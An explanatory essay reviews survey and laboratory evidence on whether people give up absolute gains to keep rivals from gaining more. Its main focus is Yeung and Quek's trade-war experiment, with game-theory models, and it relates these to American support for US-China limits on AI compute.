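# Would Americans give up gains to keep China from gaining more? Survey and laboratory evidence, and what it implies for AI compute caps

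## What does it mean to prefer relative gains, and how can an experiment show it?

A cap on the computing power that the United States and China use for AI could make both countries safer but leave the United States with a smaller lead over China than it would otherwise have. Americans' support for such a cap would depend partly on how they weigh the shared safety against the smaller lead. Political scientists have studied this kind of judgement for more than twenty years, mostly by asking people to rate trade deals in which the other country gains more or less.

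Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and a compute cap is an agreed limit on how much of it states or firms may own or use for AI. A common cap would most restrict whoever has the most compute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, found that American respondents had no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. An American with no preference about who writes the rules may still have a firm view on an agreement that helps China catch up.

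### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain is what a country gets from a policy, whatever others get. A relative gain is how much more or less it gets than another country. The Open University course *China and the USA* illustrates the difference with a trade deal. An American who cares about absolute gains asks whether the deal will make the United States better off, while one who cares about relative gains asks whether the United States will gain more or less than China. In 2010 the American economy grew by 3.0% and the Chinese economy by 10.4%, which was a decent absolute gain for the United States but a loss relative to China.

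The two standards often lead to the same choice. People using either one would approve a deal that brings the United States more than it brings China. The standards lead to different choices on a win-win policy (both countries gain) that helps China more, and on a lose-lose policy (both lose) that hurts China more. Under a win-lose policy, one country gains and the other loses.

Realists in international relations start from the absence of any authority above states, and think governments have good reason to care whether other states gain more than they do. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in the Open University's *Relative gains*, argued that two states will not cooperate, even for large gains on both sides, while each fears how the other will use its added capabilities. Wealth can pay for weapons, and a country can use its partner's dependence against it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*,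 Joseph Grieco (1988) used this reasoning to attack more optimistic theories directly. He argued that states above all want "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", and that a state will stay out of an arrangement that favours its partner even if that means forgoing large absolute gains.

Grieco was arguing against the liberal institutionalists, the best known of whom was Robert Keohane. Keohane accepted much of the realist starting point but argued that the pessimism did not follow, because institutions can help self-interested states cooperate. Much of the debate used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, gives a version in which each player loses 5 if both defect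 and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, mutual cooperation reduces each player's loss from 15 to 3, a large benefit to a player who cares about their own score. A player who cares only about the difference between the two scores sees no benefit, because the difference is zero either way.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, made the disagreement more precise. He showed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors, because a state that takes the smaller share of a good bargain still pulls ahead of every state outside it. Grieco objected to the assumptions of Snidal's model in a 1993 exchange with Snidal and Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when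 the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later argued that the result about larger numbers rests on two inaccurate assumptions. The dispute may matter less for AI than for trade. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes China and the United States as the two major AI powers, and even Snidal expects concern for relative gains to impede cooperation between two powers.

Earlier writers had mostly explained the disagreement between realists and liberals by giving states different preferences. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) instead models a concern for relative gains that changes with the constraints states face. Miller concludes that realists and liberals had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a state minds its rival's gains depends on its security environment, for example on whether attackers have an advantage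 over defenders. Arguing about which preference to assume therefore won't settle the disagreement, since the concern itself needs to be explained.

The problem is easier with citizens, because researchers can ask them. If Powell is right about states and people reason in a similar way, their answers should vary with the partner and the subject. Early evidence pointed in that direction. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for choice*, found that the weight individuals put on relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. An American might be relaxed about Canadian gains from trade and alarmed by Chinese gains in computing power without being inconsistent.

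### A model with one number

A simple formula captures the preference:

value of a deal = own gain − k × rival's gain

The number k is the weight a person puts on the rival's gain. Someone with a k of zero cares only about absolute gains, while someone with a k of one cares only about the difference between the two countries' gains. A person with a negative k would be glad when the other country does well.

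Consider a trade deal that gains the United States 10 units and China 30, where having no deal is worth zero. An American who subtracts k for each unit China gains values the deal at 10 − 30k, which is positive only if k is below one third. Someone with k = 0.2 values the deal at 4 and supports it, while someone with k = 0.5 values it at −5 and would rather the United States went without its 10.

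If people in both countries had a k of one, the deal would be worth −20 to Americans and +20 to the Chinese. Every other deal would also please one side exactly as much as it displeased the other, so cooperation would be impossible. With any k between zero and one, a sufficiently even split of the same 40 would satisfy both.

In Grieco's own, slightly different formula, k multiplies the gap between the two gains instead of the rival's whole gain. The same deal is then worth 10 − 20k, and the threshold is one half. A k of one half in Grieco's formula describes the same preferences as a k of one third in the simpler one, so anyone who compares values of k across studies has to check which formula each study uses.

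Grieco writes that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, but Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's formula is less strict. Suppose a state expects 25 from an arrangement, its partner expects 60, and k in the formula is 0.7. The value to the state is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should join. Lieshout meant this as a criticism of the formula. The phrase "cares about relative gains" is also imprecise, because it fits a person with a k of 0.01 as well as one with a k of 1, and those two people would vote differently on many agreements that favoured China.

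Lieshout also criticized Grieco for neglecting the status quo. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance and still join, because otherwise a common enemy would destroy it. Both gains in the formula therefore have to be measured against what would happen without the agreement. An American who expects an uncapped AI race to end in disaster would see a compute cap as a large gain for the United States and could accept one even with a fairly high k, while an American who thinks the danger is imaginary would see only the lost lead.

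Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, points out that when two states divide a fixed good, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other, as when two people split a dollar. A lead in compute is this kind of good, because whatever ground China gains reduces the American lead by the same amount. Both countries can, however, have more protection from a shared danger at once. A cap that narrows the lead involves both kinds of good, while most of the benefit of trade is ordinary income, so people's opinions about trade may not closely match their opinions about a cap.

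### What an experiment adds to a poll

An ordinary poll might ask people whether China gains more than the United States from trade, and then whether they support a particular trade deal. If those who think China gains more are less likely to support the deal, their belief about China's gains could be the reason. But people who already distrust China may both expect it to gain more and oppose any deal with it, and in that case changing their belief would not change their support for the deal.

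A survey experiment gets around this by randomly assigning respondents to read different versions of a vignette, a short description of a situation to judge. Druckman and colleagues, in *Experiments*, call what varies the treatment; a control group does not receive it. Because of the random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in their politics, education and feelings about China. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from EGAP, explains that researchers can therefore read a difference in the groups' answers as the effect of the text plus some random noise. The treatment effect is that average difference. Diana Mutz's *Population-Based Survey Experiments* (2011), a standard book on the method, adds that researchers can run the experiment on a sample of the whole population because nobody has to come to a laboratory.

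*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) shows how an experiment can test for a preference for relative gains. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, Eddy Yeung and Kai Quek recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into eight groups. Some groups read that the United States proposed to remove limits on imports from China, and that this would raise the welfare of both American and Chinese citizens. Half of these respondents then also read that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. Everyone rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

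The 215 people in the control group rated the policy 4.40 on average, while the 220 who read the additional text rated it 3.69. The treatment effect is the difference between these averages, a drop of 0.71 points. If the text had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten thousand.

The fall of 0.71 is an average, so it could mean that support for the deal fell a little among everybody or sharply among a minority. Yeung and Quek did not tell the control group that the two countries would gain equally, because equal gains might have made people think about fairness. Some of that group may therefore have already assumed that China would gain more, in which case the experiment understates the effect. The sample was not a random draw from the population, but Yeung and Quek got the same main results after reweighting it to match the country in age, gender,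 education and party.

### Three findings that look alike

Researchers and commentators describe several things as a preference for relative gains, and a fall in support is only one of them. The table gives three comparisons that an experimenter could put to Americans, with invented numbers, and what each answer would show in the simple model.

| What the experimenter tests | Outcomes to compare | Answer that suggests concern for relative gains | What it implies about k |
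|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a deal less when the rival gains more | US +10, China +10; or US +10, China +30 | A lower rating when China gains 30 | Above zero |
| Preferring that the rival lose | US +10, China +10; or US +10, China −10 | A higher rating when China loses 10 | Above zero, if harm to others does not bother the respondent |
| A costly relative-gains choice | US +10, China +30; or US +8, China +5 | Choosing +8 over +10 | Above 0.08 |

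Yeung and Quek's experiment on removing import limits tests whether people like a deal less when China gains more. Any k above zero, however small, would produce that result. To a person with a k of 0.01, a deal that brings the United States 10 is worth 9.9 when China gains 10 and 9.7 when China gains 30. This person likes the second deal less but would still readily accept it. The average rating in the experiment was also lower when China gained more, at 3.69 compared with 4.40, but it was still above the midpoint of 3. A respondent who switched from support to opposition did, in a sense, turn down a gain for the United States. But the vignette did not state the size of that gain or present giving it up as a way to hold China back, so it is hard to know whether the respondent saw this as a sacrifice at all.

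Another design holds the American gain fixed and lets the rival either gain or lose. In a 2017 experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, as Yeung and Quek describe it, the trade policy always brought the United States the same number of jobs, while the trade partner gained jobs in some versions and lost them in others. A person who prefers the version in which the partner loses seems to care about the gap, but the United States gives up nothing in that version. The design also brings in a second motive, because many people dislike harming others, including foreigners, a concern that social scientists call an other-regarding preference. This motive works against the wish to be ahead, so if average support is the same across versions, the reason may be that nobody cares about relative gains or that the two motives have cancelled out.

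A person who prefers relative gains may accept less for their own side so that the other side also gets less. In the table's example, the United States gives up 2 to deny China 25. A person makes that trade only if 25k is greater than 2, so k must be above 0.08. In general, k has to exceed the American sacrifice divided by the Chinese gain it prevents. Refusing the 10-and-30 deal altogether means giving up 10 to deny China 30, which again requires k to be above one third. An experimenter could estimate k by raising the sacrifice step by step, relative to the gain it prevents, until people are no longer willing to make it.

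Of the three, only this choice shows a sacrifice of the kind Waltz and Grieco described when they wrote that states pass up large gains of their own. None of the eight groups in Yeung and Quek's experiment had to choose between a larger and a smaller American gain.

Even when people give up gains to keep China from gaining more, their motive is unclear. Some may take the 8 because they see Chinese growth as a future threat, which Yeung and Quek treat as a form of self-interest, since a rival can later use its gains for coercion. Others may have what economists call inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, especially of being behind. An experiment can begin to separate these motives by offering the same choice with an unnamed country in place of China. People who object to being behind should answer much as they did before, while people who worry about Chinese power would have less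 reason to give up gains.

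## Do people pay to stay ahead in laboratory games and early surveys?

Long before the trade war between the United States and China, psychologists were offering people the choice of giving up gains to stay ahead of others. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tested whether people would favour their own group when they had nothing to gain from it and no earlier quarrel with the other group. In one experiment, they showed 48 boys paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and told each boy that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided real money between other boys. He knew their groups but not who they were, and he never gave any money to himself.

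He made each decision on a matrix, a row of paired amounts from which he had to pick one pair. One of the matrices looked like this:

| Boy from own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy from other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Each step to the right gives the boy's own group 1 more and the other group 2 more. The pair on the far right gives his group the most it can get and also gives the two groups their largest combined total. The pair on the far left gives his group its largest lead, 6, but its smallest amount, 7. Under the formula in the previous section (own gain minus k times the rival's gain), a boy with a k above one half should choose the pair on the far left, and a boy with a k below one half should choose the pair on the far right.

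The boys favoured their own group. In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) read the early experiments as showing that people tend to choose the largest lead over the other group, not the largest profit for their own. It is harder to say how many people do so, because researchers in this tradition often compare a person's answers on two or more matrices and report a "pull", which measures how strongly a motive such as the wish for a lead affects the answers. A moderate average pull could come from a few people who always choose the lead or from many who lean slightly towards it.

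Critics also suspected that the method invited favouritism. The group label was almost the only thing a boy knew about the recipients, so he could reasonably have concluded that the experimenter wanted him to use it. Sidanius and colleagues think later work ruled this explanation out, but other psychologists went on raising it. The boy also lost no money by his choice, since any sacrifice fell on another member of his group. That makes the matrices a fair model of answering a survey about a trade deal, where respondents rarely lose money by their answers.

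### Vladimir's choice

Sidanius and colleagues counted the people who chose to stay ahead. They named this choice after an Eastern European fable in which God offers the peasant Vladimir anything he wants, but will give his neighbour Ivan twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

The researchers gave a questionnaire to 186 White undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. At the end, it asked them to imagine that the university's governing board was giving money to student organizations, some predominantly White and others mainly for minorities. The 176 students who answered chose among seven ways to divide the money, which match every second column of the matrix above, with the amounts in millions of dollars.

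| To White organizations | To minority organizations | White lead | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | −4 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | −2 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | +2 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | +4 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 4.5% |

In total, 28 students (15.8%) chose one of the last three rows. Each of those choices gave White organizations at least $8 million less than the top row but left them ahead.

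The students who chose the even split also turned money down. They gave up $6 million for White organizations, which left minority organizations with $12 million less. That fits the definition of a costly relative-gains choice, but a belief in equal treatment would produce the same answer and is probably the more likely reason on an American campus. The total also falls from $44 million in the top row to $8 million in the bottom row, so a student who thought the university spent too much on student organizations had a reason to choose a lower row that had nothing to do with rivalry.

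Two attitudes predicted who leaned towards the lead. One was social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, measured with items such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". The other was the belief that groups compete for a fixed supply of resources, for instance that better jobs for African Americans mean fewer good jobs for Whites. With the other measures held constant, a student one standard deviation higher in social dominance orientation scored 0.27 standard deviations further towards the lead, compared with 0.18 for perceived competition. How strongly students identified with their own ethnic group made no difference, although the theory behind Tajfel's experiments implies that it should.

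Together, the measures accounted for only about 14% of the variation between students. These are correlations, so they don't establish that a belief in competition caused the differences. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Mutz and Kim later used social dominance orientation to study opinions about trade.

### One weight for being behind, another for being ahead

The even split is awkward for a model with a single k. Unless k is exactly one half, that model always sends people to one end of the matrix, yet more than half of the students stopped in the middle. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 that can explain this. They gave people two weights, one for being behind and one for being ahead:

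value = own gain − α × (how far one is behind) − β × (how far one is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. In their model of inequity aversion, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that neither weight is negative, that β is below 1, and that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead.

On the matrix, someone with an α of 1.5 and a β of 0.25 would value the pair 19 and 25 at 19 − 1.5 × 6, or 10, because it leaves their side 6 behind. They would value the even split at the full 13, and the pair 7 and 1 at 7 − 0.25 × 6, or 5.5. They would therefore choose the even split, as would anyone with an α above 1. Nobody who fits Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions would choose the pair 7 and 1, because preferring it to the even split requires a β below −1, which means enjoying each dollar of lead more than a dollar of one's own.

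*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles and finds averages of 0.467 for being behind (α) and 0.331 for being ahead. The estimates vary widely, and around 40% of those for α are zero or negative. Someone with the average weights would choose the pair 19 and 25, which is worth 16.2 to them, over the even split. The majority for the even split in Los Angeles is therefore larger than these averages suggest, perhaps because those students were dividing somebody else's money.

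We can apply these averages to the trade deals in the previous section by supposing that Americans treat the United States and China as two players in a game. A deal that brings the United States 10 and China 30 is then worth 10 − 0.467 × 20, or about 0.7, so the average person would just about accept it. A deal that brings the United States 8 and China 5 is worth 7.0, so the average person would much prefer it, giving up 2 for the United States to keep China from gaining another 25.

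In laboratory games, the typical player pays to avoid falling behind but not to get further ahead. If the United States could have 10 while China got 5, or 8 while China got nothing, someone who weighs the two payoffs as the average player does would choose the first and be glad that China got its 5.

Applying this to countries requires knowing whether people compare gains or totals. Games mostly avoid that question because the two players usually start as equals, so whoever gains more also ends up with more. Countries start from different positions. Suppose the United States begins with 100 and China with 60, and a deal gives them 10 and 30 more, respectively. An American who compares gains sees the United States 20 behind, while one who compares totals sees it 20 ahead, at 110 to 90. Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, the second American likes the deal more than the gain of 10 alone would justify,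 because the gap has narrowed from 40 to 20, and would reject it only with a β below −0.5. Inequity aversion therefore gives people a reason to object when China closes part of an American lead only if they compare gains alone. If they compare totals, they must object because they like the lead itself or fear what China could do with its gains.

### What people pay with their own money

Students who divide a university's budget lose nothing by choosing a lead, but participants in economists' experiments pay for that choice with real money. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews several decades of this research.

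The best-known example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting an offer of $20 out of $100 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80, so the responder pays 25 cents for each dollar the proposer loses. At an offer of $40, the price is 67 cents. Many responders in societies around the world reject uneven offers. Proposers often seem to expect this, and responders end up with about 40% of the money on average.

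Responders may reject a stingy offer to punish the proposer for choosing it, rather than because they mind the gap in payoffs. Rejections also depend on whether refusing achieves anything, and they fall sharply when several responders compete for the same offer. A responder who expects someone else to accept can't stop the proposer from profiting, and would only lose the small share by refusing. An American who opposes a deal with China might reason the same way on hearing that other countries would sign it instead.

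In simpler tasks, the chooser has no reason to punish the other person. In one task that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin gave to students, the chooser received 400 either way and decided whether another person got 400 or 750. 31% chose 400. In another task, the chooser could keep 400 and leave the other person with 400, or accept 375 so that the other person got 750. Half of the students accepted 375, the opposite of what a concern for relative gains would lead them to do.

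The economist Rudolf Kerschbamer developed a more systematic test. People repeatedly choose between an equal split and an unequal one, sometimes with themselves ahead and sometimes behind, and the cost of helping or hurting the other person varies. They are then classified into four types based on their answers. Fehr and Charness list the results for five groups of students in Austria, Germany and Poland, and for several broader samples, including one of 1,000 Americans.

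| Type | Typical behaviour | 1,000 Americans | Student samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Pays to raise the other person's earnings | 27.5% | 28% to 50% |
| Inequality averse | Pays to cut the earnings of someone who is ahead and to raise those of someone who is behind | 41.9% | 7% to 12% |
| Envious or spiteful | Pays to cut the other person's earnings and never to raise them | 8.3% | 2% to 10% |
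| Selfish | Pays for neither | 16.6% | 29% to 58% |

Roughly half of the Americans were willing to pay something to reduce the earnings of a person who was doing better than they were. Far fewer, at most 8.3%, would pay to hurt someone who was already behind. The true share may be lower because the 8.3% includes people who would pay to reduce the earnings of someone ahead of them but are indifferent once they are ahead.

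### How much people differ

*Fair is Fair* (2015), by the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun, brought these differences into the study of diplomacy. In its experiment, participants first made nine choices about how many points they and a stranger would get. In a typical choice, they could take 500 points and give the other person 500, which psychologists call prosocial, take 560 and give 300 (individualistic), or take 500 and give 100 (competitive).

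The competitive option is an unusually clean test of whether people will give up points to get further ahead, because someone who picks 560 for themselves and 300 for the other person already leads by 260. Choosing 500 and 100 instead raises the lead to 400 but means giving up 60 points, or 0.3 points for each point denied to the other person. Across the nine questions this ratio ranges from 0.25 to 0.35, so a person who consistently chooses the competitive option must have a k above roughly one third.

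Kertzer and Rathbun combined the competitive and individualistic choices into a single "proself" category, because the two types tend to behave alike in bargaining and little in their theory depended on the difference between absolute and relative gains. Their results therefore cannot show how many participants would have accepted a smaller gain for a larger lead. They do show a sharp divide, with most participants giving either nine proself answers or none.

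The participants then bargained in pairs. The player who received the offer had the stronger position in the first round, but the advantage passed to the player who made the offers if the game went on. With this advantage, proself players cut their offers by 4.1 points on average and prosocial players by 3.6, a modest difference on the edge of statistical significance. Differences between individual players mattered much more to whether bargaining failed, accounting for 60.5% of the variation in the first round and 37.9% in later rounds. *Fair is Fair* reports that prosocial players began to behave like proself players when their partners were consistently selfish.

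An average k can hide this kind of split. If half the public has a k of zero and the other half a k of 0.6, half would favour a deal that gains America 10 and China 30, and half would reject it. A person with the average k of 0.3 would narrowly accept the deal.

### Students, small sums and strangers

Much of this evidence comes from students. Pechar and Kranton (2016), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, found that experiments with meaningless groups rely too heavily on students and on white, middle-class people in Western countries. In games with money, student results probably understate how many Americans would pay to avoid falling behind, because the broader samples that Fehr and Charness review contain many more people who are averse to inequality and somewhat more who are envious. The American sample is not directly comparable with the European students, but broad samples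 in Denmark and Germany also differ from students in this direction.

Small stakes are less of a problem than they seem, since Fehr and Charness note that many of the same behaviours persist in experiments with up to $10,000 at stake. A more serious problem is that the winner cannot use the money to threaten the other player next year. Economists deliberately keep many games anonymous and limit them to a single round, so that nobody acts out of concern for reputation or future benefit. But Waltz and Grieco's whole reason for worrying about a rival's gains was how the rival might use them in the future. The games measure only the dislike of another's success that remains without that reason. An American's k towards China would include this dislike plus any fear of Chinese power, which a game between strangers cannot measure.

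Some evidence suggests that rivalry raises the weight people put on being behind. Fehr and Charness compare games in which players respond to each other's moves with simpler tasks in which one person divides the money. The average weight on being behind is 0.727 in the interactive games and 0.266 in the simpler tasks. They suggest that players in the interactive games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If so, a competitive setting nearly triples the weight, even with no security at stake.

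Players also keep more of their money when they have earned it, for instance by doing well in a quiz, than when they received it by chance. Most games use unearned money, so Americans who believe their country earned its lead in technology may guard that lead more closely than players guard money an experimenter gave them.

### The first questions about countries

Surveys can add the missing rival by naming a country. Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro built twelve scenarios for a 2001 study of how Americans think about trade. In 2002 Mulford and Berejekian published *Behavioral decision theory and the gains debate in international politics*, which related the study of how people actually make choices to the debate over absolute and relative gains. The same year Rousseau published his study of students at four American universities and residents of Virginia. One of his questions set small gains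 for the United States against major gains for Russia, China, Japan or Canada.

Anyone who turns such an arrangement down gives up only a small American gain to prevent a much larger foreign one. If a "major" gain is five times a "small" one, a person with a k just above one fifth would refuse. But the wording doesn't specify the ratio, and people may imagine different amounts for Canada and for China. Rousseau's finding that the opponent matters could therefore reflect the size of the gains people imagine as well as how much they mind them.

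Rousseau's respondents often did not follow a single rule. Some looked for equity, as most of the students in Los Angeles did. Others sought relative gains when their country stood to gain and absolute gains when it stood to lose. In the previous section's example, choosing +8 for the United States and +5 for China over +10 and +30 requires a k above 0.08. Suppose the choice is between losses instead, and the United States can lose 10 while China loses 30, or lose 8 while China loses 5. Anyone with a k above 0.08 should choose to lose 10, for the same reason they chose +8 before. A person who follows the mixed strategy also chooses +8 in the first case, but chooses to lose 8 in the second because that is the smaller loss for the United States.

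No single k describes such a person's preference. It also matters whether an agreement looks like a gain or a loss, and the same agreement can often look like either. A treaty that prevents a disaster is a gain compared with the disaster but a loss compared with today's freedom of action. Rousseau's finding suggests that people who see the treaty as a way to limit losses would care less about how much the other side benefits.

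Researchers also have to decide whether to measure a lead as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose one policy brings the United States 10 and China 2, and another brings them 30 and 18. The first gives the United States five times as much as China, and the second less than twice as much, but the difference is 8 under the first and 12 under the second. An American who cares about the difference gets both a larger gain and a larger lead from the second policy, while one who cares about the ratio has to give up 20 to keep the higher ratio. The formula with a single k does not predict that sacrifice unless k is above 1.25, which is higher than it would be for someone who cared only about the difference.

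Economic news often mixes the two measures. If an economy of 100 grows by 3% and an economy of 20 grows by 10%, the larger adds 3 and the smaller adds 2. The difference between them grows from 80 to 81, while the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.7. A respondent who reads the growth rates will think the smaller country is catching up, while one who reads the amounts may think it is falling further behind.

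## Does support for a trade deal fall when China gains more than the United States?

Yeung and Quek gave no figures in their 2018 trade-war experiment, so they did not have to choose between differences and ratios. Respondents read who would gain, who would lose and, in half the cases, whether the gain or the loss was larger.

The comparison in the first section came from two of the eight groups. The other six read about an unnamed "Country X" instead of China, a proposal to impose import limits instead of removing them, or both. Removing limits would benefit both countries (win-win), while imposing them would benefit Americans and hurt the other country's citizens (win-lose). In each case, about half of the respondents also read how the effects compared in size. They read that the other country would gain more than the United States if limits were removed, or that it would lose significantly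 more than the United States gained if they were imposed. All respondents rated the policy they read about on the same scale from 0 to 6 and could explain their answer in their own words.

| Policy | Average support, basic text | Average support, further passage added | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits on China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | 0.0004 |
| Remove limits on Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
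| Impose limits on China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 | 0.006 |
| Impose limits on Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

The added passage put the United States behind under a proposal to remove limits, and further ahead under a proposal to impose them. Someone who cares only about relative gains should therefore have become less supportive of removing limits and more supportive of imposing them. But average support fell in all four rows.

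### When both countries gain

Average support was 1.40 points above the neutral midpoint among respondents who read the basic text about removing limits on China. Learning that China would gain more than the United States cut that margin by about half, leaving average support above neutral.

An average above the midpoint does not guarantee majority support, so it helps to count supporters as well. Yeung and Quek counted anyone who answered 4, 5 or 6 as a supporter. Support was 10.7 percentage points lower among people who read that China would gain more. About one respondent in nine therefore stopped supporting a policy that would make Americans better off, and some of them only moved to neutral. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points.

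The standard deviation of the answers rose from 1.92 to 2.22, which suggests that support fell more for some people than for others. If everyone had lowered their rating by the same amount, it would not have changed. Part of the increase could come from the scale, because people who liked the deal a lot could not rate it above 6 and so bunched there. For Country X, the standard deviation was 1.70 with and without the further passage.

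Support may have fallen partly because respondents assumed a smaller American gain, rather than because they minded China's gain. Yeung and Quek's text didn't state the size of the American gain. A respondent who reads that both countries will gain might imagine 10 for each, while one who reads that China will gain significantly more might imagine 5 for the United States and 15 for China. The second respondent would rate the deal lower even with a k of zero. The same wording about Country X should have led respondents to the same assumption, but support fell less in that case. This suggests that the assumption isn't the whole explanation, although the comparison between China and Country X is uncertain, for reasons given below.

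### When the other country loses

The results for imposing limits are harder to explain by a simple wish to be ahead. In the model with a single k, a bigger loss for the rival makes a policy more attractive to anyone with a k above zero. Yet support fell by 0.57 when respondents read that Chinese losses would exceed American gains, and by 0.80 when the other country was Country X. No single k can explain both these results and the results for removing limits, because k would have to be negative here and positive there.

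Fehr and Schmidt's model, which has one penalty for being behind and another for being ahead, fits both results of the experiment. In this model, the average respondent disliked China gaining more because it put Americans behind, and disliked China losing more because it put Americans too far ahead. Reluctance to hurt people would also explain the second result. Yeung and Quek think both motives influenced respondents.

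They also point out that an American who opposes removing limits leaves Chinese citizens where they already are, while one who supports imposing limits takes something away from them. People who want to think well of themselves may find it easier to withhold a benefit than to inflict a loss. If so, the same person could refuse to help China get ahead and also refuse to make it worse off.

The written explanations support this reading. Yeung and Quek sorted the explanations from the imposition groups by hand, after setting aside the 13% they could not interpret. When the partner was China, the share of answers showing concern for others rose by 16 percentage points among people who read about the larger losses, and the share of self-serving answers fell by 16 points. When the partner was Country X, the first share rose by 13 points and the second fell by 16. Most people who expressed concern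 for others said they did not want to harm foreigners; "I don't want anyone to suffer" is a typical answer. A smaller number appealed to equality or fairness, and a few described themselves as citizens of the world. Because other researchers can't easily reproduce hand sorting, Yeung and Quek also ran two automated word counts, which gave results in the same direction.

These answers are weaker evidence than the ratings, because people who had just read about large foreign losses had more reason to mention them, even if something else had moved their rating. But the ratings also fell, so the respondents weren't just repeating what they had read.

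A more self-interested explanation is that Americans feared China or Country X would retaliate. Yeung and Quek found that the share of respondents' explanations mentioning retaliation did not increase when the foreign losses were larger. They also reasoned that people who dislike risk should worry more about a trade war, but found no sign that these people reacted more strongly than everyone else. Some respondents may have hoped that restraint would earn better treatment later, but few said so.

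Yeung and Quek are less sure they can rule out concern for the world as a whole. If foreigners lose more than Americans gain, the policy leaves the two countries worse off in total. Very few people gave this reason, but all who did had read the further passage.

### Is China special?

Support for removing limits fell by 0.71 when the partner was China and by 0.29 when it was Country X. Only the fall for China was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Yeung and Quek conclude that relative gains matter particularly when the partner is China.

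But two effects can fall on either side of that standard without differing much from each other. To test whether China is special, one has to compare the two falls directly. Each has a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, and dividing each fall by its published t-statistic recovers it:

China: 0.714 ÷ 3.584 = 0.199

Country X: 0.290 ÷ 1.739 = 0.167

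Difference between the falls: 0.714 − 0.290 = 0.424

Standard error of the difference: √(0.199² + 0.167²) = 0.260

The difference is 1.63 times its standard error. If China and Country X had the same effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly smaller effect for China (by 0.09 points) to a much larger one (by 0.93). The evidence for a difference is even weaker in the share of supporters, which fell by 10.7 percentage points for China and 5.9 for Country X. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten if the two had the same effect.

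The experiment suggests that China is special but does not establish it. The four removal groups had 850 people in total, but if the true difference is 0.42, it would take about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Naming China had a clearer effect by itself: Americans were less supportive of a deal with China even when they read nothing about who would gain more. Among people who read only the basic text, average support for removing limits was 4.40 for China and 4.89 for Country X. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

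In the imposition groups, by contrast, respondents were about as keen to impose limits on China (3.39) as on Country X (3.38). They were surveyed during a trade war, in a year when only 38% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China.

Even a precise comparison between China and Country X would leave some doubt about what makes China different. Respondents had to imagine Country X, and some may have pictured a poor country or an ally. China differs from such countries in size and wealth as well as in being a rival. A named country of similar size that Americans regard as friendly would be a better comparison, though none fits perfectly.

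### Nationalists, hawks and Republicans

Yeung and Quek asked three quarters of their sample whether they agreed that "Everyone should support their country even when it is wrong", and classed those who did as nationalists. *Deescalating a Trade War* (Quek and Yeung 2026) compares nationalists with other respondents in the removal half of the 2018 data. The two groups rated the deal about equally when they had read only the basic text. Nationalists rated it 1.29 points lower than the others among people who read that China would gain more, and 0.93 points lower among those who read the same about Country X.

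Nationalists who read that China would gain more gave the deal an average of 2.76, which is below the midpoint, while other respondents gave it about 4.05. Support may have reversed among these nationalists, but there were only 62 of them, and the margin of error runs from 2.17 to 3.35. The pattern was similar among Republicans and among hawks, who favour a tough foreign policy.

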